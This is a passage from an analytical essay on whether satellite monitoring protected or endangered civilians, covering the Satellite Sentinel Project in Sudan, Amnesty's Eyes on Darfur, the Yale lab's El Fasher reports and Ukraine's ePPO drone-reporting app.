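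Two of the obligations directly counter the belief that technology protects people. The first forbids an organisation to use a technology merely because it can, and requires the need and the expected benefit to be "clear, causal, and defined". SSP would have had to state in advance which civilians a report was supposed to help and how. The fourth forbids organisations to assume that technology is "protection neutral" or "protection positive", and requires them to assess it as a possible threat in its own right. Campo and colleagues include the danger that an armed group will mistake aid workers or local people for spies because of the equipment they use. If an organisation cannot reconcile an activity with its duty to the people affected, it may have to stop or never begin, which answers the question of whether practice should wait much more clearly than anyone did in 2012.

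It is less clear that the obligations would have applied to SSP. Campo and colleagues wrote that advocacy campaigns may not count as humanitarian information activities, and that humanitarian work must stay separate from politics and military operations. SSP published images of armies to pressure governments. On a strict reading, the programme's most developed rules may not have covered the kind of project it grew out of. The fourth obligation is broader because it also mentions negligence in activities outside the definition.

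The third step did not follow. Scarnecchia and Raymond reported in *At the era of “humanitarian digitisation”, lifting the veil of newness*, written after the Signal Code, that the field still had no minimum technical standards for its information work, and not even a proposed process for developing them. Providing such standards had been the Signal Program's first aim. Meier's doubt about who could adopt a code for such a scattered field looks stronger in hindsight, although the ICRC process he favoured had not filled the gap either.

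Scarnecchia and Raymond named three other gaps. The UN coordinates aid through "clusters", groups of agencies that each handle one kind of assistance, but no cluster was responsible for satellite imagery and mapping. Organisations also tended to choose their data tools after a disaster had begun, and so tested them on people in danger. Finally, the sector had no established way to report harm or near misses. When a company broke into a competitor's aid-data platform, Red Rose, to expose its weaknesses, the sector had no common channel for recording the problem and checking that other agencies had fixed it. A reporting system would also supply some of the cases that Sandvik and Raymond's theory lacks, if organisations were willing to describe their own failures.

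Scarnecchia and Raymond proposed that the sector first agree on rights and obligations, then decide which technologies most urgently needed standards, and finally bring practitioners and affected communities together to plan those standards. They pointed to the Cash Learning Partnership, a network for agencies that give people money instead of goods, as proof that shared guidance was possible. Its members had organised their guidance around delivering aid rather than any particular technology.

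Raymond left the Signal Program in 2018 and later taught at Yale, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Nathaniel Raymond*. According to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, standards and ethics were one of the programme's four main areas of work between 2012 and 2022, alongside satellite analysis, early warning of atrocities and the use of mobile technology by vulnerable people. In 2023 the programme launched an Atrocity Prevention Lab, which uses mapping and other spatial methods to help prevent atrocities and conflict.

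## What the evidence shows about protection and harm

To find out whether monitoring protected or endangered anyone, a researcher would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the same record can support opposite conclusions.

The Satellite Sentinel Project (SSP) issued a warning before Sudan's army invaded Abyei in May 2011. It issued another in January 2012, when its analysts saw the army building roads towards the Kauda Valley in the Nuba Mountains, in a pattern they called almost identical to the one before the Abyei invasion. In ReliefWeb's *Satellite Images Show Artillery Barrage in S. Kordofan*, Raymond said he feared an offensive within weeks. But SSP recorded no capture of the valley in its pilot report, which covers events up to June 2012.

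In Abyei, SSP seems to have forecast the attack accurately but failed to deter it. In Kauda, its warning may have deterred an attack, but the analysts might also have misread the roads, the army might have postponed the attack for its own reasons, or the rebels might have held the army off. If Abyei counts as proof of good forecasting and Kauda as proof of deterrence, then SSP is judged a success whether or not an attack follows its warning.

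### Deterrence

Two more of SSP's warnings came before attacks. On 26 May 2011 its analysts reported infantry, artillery and armour assembling at the El Obeid barracks and warned of further attacks on civilians. The army's assault on Kadugli began ten days later. On 23 September they warned that an armoured force was about 64 kilometres from Kurmuk, and the army captured the town on 2 November.

*Sudan* (Heck, Davies and colleagues, 2013) compared more than 40,000 square kilometres of archived satellite imagery with over 2,000 published reports of incidents between January 2011 and mid-2012, almost exactly the period of SSP's pilot. It found evidence that armed groups had deliberately destroyed more than 2,000 homes and other structures. Monitoring therefore did not make the region safe, but it could still have had a smaller effect, because nobody knows how many buildings armed groups would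 have destroyed without it.

Monitoring probably changed what some perpetrators did after killing people. In Global Brief, Raymond and two SSP colleagues described the apparent concealment of a mass grave in Sudan under a water tower. Hiding a grave is better evidence that somebody feared exposure than hiding a tank, which might be hidden to protect it from attack. The fear came too late to save the victims, and hiding the grave made the crime harder to document.

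An earlier project came closer to allowing a comparison. In June 2007 Amnesty International launched Eyes on Darfur, a website where anyone could look at satellite images of 12 villages that had not yet been attacked. Amnesty International (2007) wanted to warn Sudan's government that "these and other areas in the region" were under constant watch. It also hoped that public pressure would persuade President Omar al-Bashir to admit peacekeepers. According to Amnesty International USA's *Darfur* (2009), government forces and allied Janjaweed militias attacked four of the 12 villages between January 2008 and March 2009.

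Amnesty did not pick the 12 villages at random, which matters when interpreting the discouraging fact that four were attacked. WBFO's *Sudan's At-Risk Villages Get Help from Satellites* (2007) reported that Amnesty chose villages that were near water and other important resources or faced threats. Such villages were more likely than most to be attacked, whether or not anyone photographed them. The sample is also very small. Even if it had been random, four attacks would be compatible with an underlying risk of anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The real uncertainty is greater, because one military campaign can destroy several neighbouring villages.

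It is also unclear how closely Amnesty was watching. WBFO reported that new images would appear within days of each other, but Amnesty announced the four attacks only in November 2009, a few weeks after updating the site and more than six months after the period in question. If the site showed nothing new for that long, an attacker had little reason to believe the surveillance was constant. The attacks would then be evidence about the effect of an empty threat, and weaker evidence about what a credible one could do.

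Notley and Webb-Gannon (2016), in a review of how rights groups use satellites, cite an earlier judgement that the effect of such images on violence is "impossible to prove". This is true for a single village, but a researcher can estimate an average effect across many villages. The political scientist Grant Gordon, in *Monitoring conflict to deter violence*, proposed to study the effect at three levels: worldwide trends in monitoring, the satellite project in Darfur, and the decisions of individual members of the Congolese army. The project description does not report any results.

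A good test of the Darfur project would compare the 12 villages with others that had faced similar danger before June 2007. Fewer attacks on the watched villages would suggest deterrence, and more would suggest provocation. But attackers might move to villages that Amnesty was not showing, and the watched ones would then look safer although just as many people died. Amnesty also told the government that "other areas" were under watch, so a commander who believed the warning might have held back everywhere, and the comparison would miss that effect.

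The part of Gordon's project on Congolese soldiers addresses what the people who carry out violence believe about being watched, which cannot be learned by counting burned villages.

### Publics and governments

It is easier to trace whether monitoring reached politicians. According to the Satellite Sentinel Project (SSP), more than 60 members of the United States Congress cited its reports. The best example is from March 2012, when a satellite photographed what appeared to be a Sudanese Antonov transport plane flying near plumes of smoke in South Kordofan. Clooney and Prendergast presented the report containing this image to President Obama, and it was part of a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, but SSP listed no decision that followed from it.

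SSP's former staff reached a similar verdict on the whole pilot. In *While We Watched*, Raymond and colleagues concluded that giving policymakers and the public a better picture of events did not by itself appear to affect whether governments responded, at least in Sudan. SSP had hoped to change the "balance of consequences" for armed groups and policymakers, but they wrote that the evidence so far did not show it had. All five had helped prepare the pilot report a year earlier, in which SSP claimed to have shown that satellites could be used to protect civilians. Their later verdict is more believable because people seldom publish such a retreat from their own claims.

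Raymond and colleagues offered several explanations. They thought the novelty of the satellites and Clooney's fame had often drawn attention away from the findings, and they accepted that complaints of bias were "not without merit". The Enough Project and Not On Our Watch openly opposed Bashir's government, and Clooney was arrested in a protest at the Sudanese embassy in Washington while Harvard was still producing SSP's reports. Harvard's analysts worked independently, but their reports carried the campaign's brand.

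If governments ignored SSP because it looked partisan, a more neutral monitor might do better, but no monitor would if they already knew what was happening and did not want to intervene. Lack of time is a weak excuse in the case of Abyei. In a statement carried by The World (2012), Clements complained that the international community had not heeded warnings issued six weeks in advance.

An older case also points to a lack of will. According to Notley and Webb-Gannon, the American military delayed releasing satellite images of mass graves in 1995, during the Bosnian war, to avoid criticism for failing to prevent the murders. A government that already has such images does not need an outside group to inform it. Publishing them might still embarrass it into acting, as SSP hoped, but in Sudan the embarrassment was not enough.

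Raymond and colleagues claimed one indirect success, that SSP's publicity meant policymakers had to pay attention. The citations and hearings support the claim about attention. But attention was useful to the villages under bombardment only if it led to something else.

### El Fasher

Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, went to war in April 2023, and the fighting soon spread to Darfur. The World's *Tracking atrocities in Sudan* (2023) revived the old hope about satellites. It argued that the Janjaweed had been able to kill so many people in Darfur two decades earlier because the region was remote and nobody was there to witness the crimes. This is doubtful, because when Amnesty launched Eyes on Darfur in 2007, its secretary general, Irene Khan, spoke of "four years of outrage" that Sudan's government had ignored.

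Raymond now led the monitoring at Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab. This time a government had asked for the information. The US State Department paid for the lab's work as part of the Sudan Conflict Observatory programme, according to Sudan War Monitor's *American-funded conflict monitors release report with satellite photos*, and the lab's early reports included images of burned villages in Darfur. Temple-Raston (2024), in *From overhead, satellites are tracking and trying to prevent violence in Sudan*, described researchers combining images with intelligence from the ground in an effort to prevent a repeat of the earlier slaughter.

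The Observatory was monitoring El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, long before the city fell to the RSF on 26 October 2025. *Satellite imagery could aid in seeking justice for human rights violations* (Holland, 2024) describes an Observatory report, published some 17 months earlier, on how fighting in the city affected civilians between 9 and 27 May 2024, with before-and-after pictures of destroyed property. By the time the city fell, the Yale lab had issued nearly 70 reports on the siege.

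Raymond told ABC News (2025) that the killing took place within 72 hours of the takeover. The lab's analysts saw clusters consistent with human bodies in a hospital, in residential neighbourhoods and on the edge of the city. Geeska's *Satellite images show possible mass killings, body disposal by RSF* (2025) reports that in images from the first three days of November, they found freshly dug pits and more clusters consistent with bodies near a former children's hospital that the RSF had turned into a detention site. Sudan Tribune's *Satellite images show 150 sites consistent with mass graves* (2025) reports that the lab had counted 150 clusters consistent with human remains by mid-December.

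After El Fasher fell, paramilitaries began posting videos of themselves killing people, Raymond said in GPS Daily's *In Sudan satellite images uncover atrocities in El Fasher*. Deterrence by exposure relies on perpetrators wanting to stay anonymous, but these men identified themselves. Their commanders may have been more cautious. The pits are consistent with an effort to hide evidence, though an occupying force also has practical reasons to bury bodies. The threat of exposure may have worried some people in the RSF, but it did not prevent a massacre.

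El Fasher also weakens the idea that governments fail to act because they lack information. The United States had paid for monitoring of the war, and anyone could read about the findings. After the city fell, outsiders still could not get in, despite repeated calls for humanitarian corridors. The lab, a university group with no celebrity backer, was also a more conventional source than SSP, so SSP's reputation for bias cannot fully explain the lack of a response. The reports may still have led some families to leave El Fasher earlier, and a body count would not include people who got away.

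### Warning the people in danger

Investigators can in principle establish more easily whether a warning helped than whether a threat deterred anyone, because survivors can explain why they left. An investigator could have asked the refugees from Kurmuk whether and when they heard SSP's warning on the radio, and whether they were already packing by then. People forget and may want to please the interviewer, but their answers would still be much better evidence than a comparison of dates.

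Kaplan and Rhoads identify nine ways civilians use technology to protect themselves in war, including early warning, coordination, recording abuses and answering false rumours. One of their two case studies is about the White Helmets, volunteer rescuers in Syria. Kaplan and Rhoads conclude that some technologies strengthen protective work people already do, such as warning neighbours or publicly shaming an armed group, and make a few new kinds possible, such as countering disinformation. They also find that technology can worsen existing dangers and create new ones.

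Kaplan and Rhoads make a more modest claim than the one Sandvik and Raymond criticised, that technology itself has a protective effect. In their account, protection comes from people who organise themselves, and phones make those people quicker or better informed. Case studies are well suited to showing how that happens, but they cannot establish how many lives phones save on average, particularly if researchers study groups that survived long enough to become known.

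Ukraine's ePPO app, which lets civilians report incoming Russian drones and missiles, is an unusually direct example of protection. According to *Technology and the Civilianization of Warfare*, air defence units combine the reports with radar and other data, using AI to estimate each weapon's target and route, and one civilian's alert reportedly led to the shooting down of a Kalibr cruise missile. The warning works because it goes to someone who can destroy the missile, whereas SSP had nobody who could respond in that way.

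Civilians can also flee, as they might after a warning, and still not be safe. After the army attacked Kadugli in June 2011, several thousand people gathered around the UN mission's compound, and SSP confirmed their presence from satellite images. Witnesses told the Enough Project that a Sudanese police force with a base next door repeatedly abused, kidnapped and killed people seeking shelter. The several thousand were later reported missing, and SSP still did not know where they were when it published its pilot report a year later. They had already fled and needed someone to defend the place where they had gathered.

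### Evidence of harm

Evidence that monitoring hurts civilians, like evidence that it protects them, doesn't establish cause. Four of the 12 villages that Amnesty put on the internet were later attacked and the other eight survived, but this doesn't prove that the website provoked the attackers or saved the other villages.

The evidence is mostly accusation and inference. In January 2012 Sudan's army accused SSP of passing information to the rebels, and a spokesman called its work "a hostile operation". Raymond replied through ReliefWeb that SSP was impartial, never published GPS coordinates, and showed the army's positions only when they threatened civilians. His reply is a good answer to the charge of taking sides, but it is less convincing on whether SSP's reports could have helped one side, because a reader who knew the area would not need coordinates to find a base that SSP had placed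 on a named road. The army also had an interest in discrediting people documenting its conduct, so its complaint is poor evidence that the rebels gained anything.

Even if the accusation was false, it could have endangered anyone the army suspected of informing SSP. To show that this happened, an investigator would need people the army detained, or the officers who questioned them, to testify that the questions were about SSP.

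Privacy International's *Satellite system for detecting human rights abuses may also provide help* argues more broadly that SSP became an active participant in the conflict because it published what it saw while the fighting continued and the fighters could respond. Helicopters left a Sudanese airbase within hours of an SSP report, which shows that armed forces reacted to publication, but the move might have made nearby civilians safer or merely endangered different ones.

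Brookings' *Satellite imagery augments power and responsibility of human rights groups* describes publishing a satellite image as part of a long tradition of open letters and public pressure. It concludes, however, that a group that misreads an image, or releases the wrong one, carries a heavier responsibility.

One reason so little harm has been documented may be that monitors have not looked for it systematically. Raymond and colleagues recalled having to weigh the unintended consequences of publishing, but their assessment of the pilot is about SSP's influence on governments. They discussed why officials did not respond, and did not try to trace what armed groups did with the reports or what then happened to people living nearby.

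Ukraine's app shows that a technology can protect and endanger the same people. A person who reports a missile may save a neighbourhood, but is also giving an army targeting information. Russian forces could treat that person as a combatant, or treat everyone with a phone as a possible spotter. Researchers could look for this harm in a way they never could with SSP, because the app records who reported what and when. They could compare those records with later arrests and killings in areas that Russia captured, provided that Ukraine kept the records out of Russian hands.
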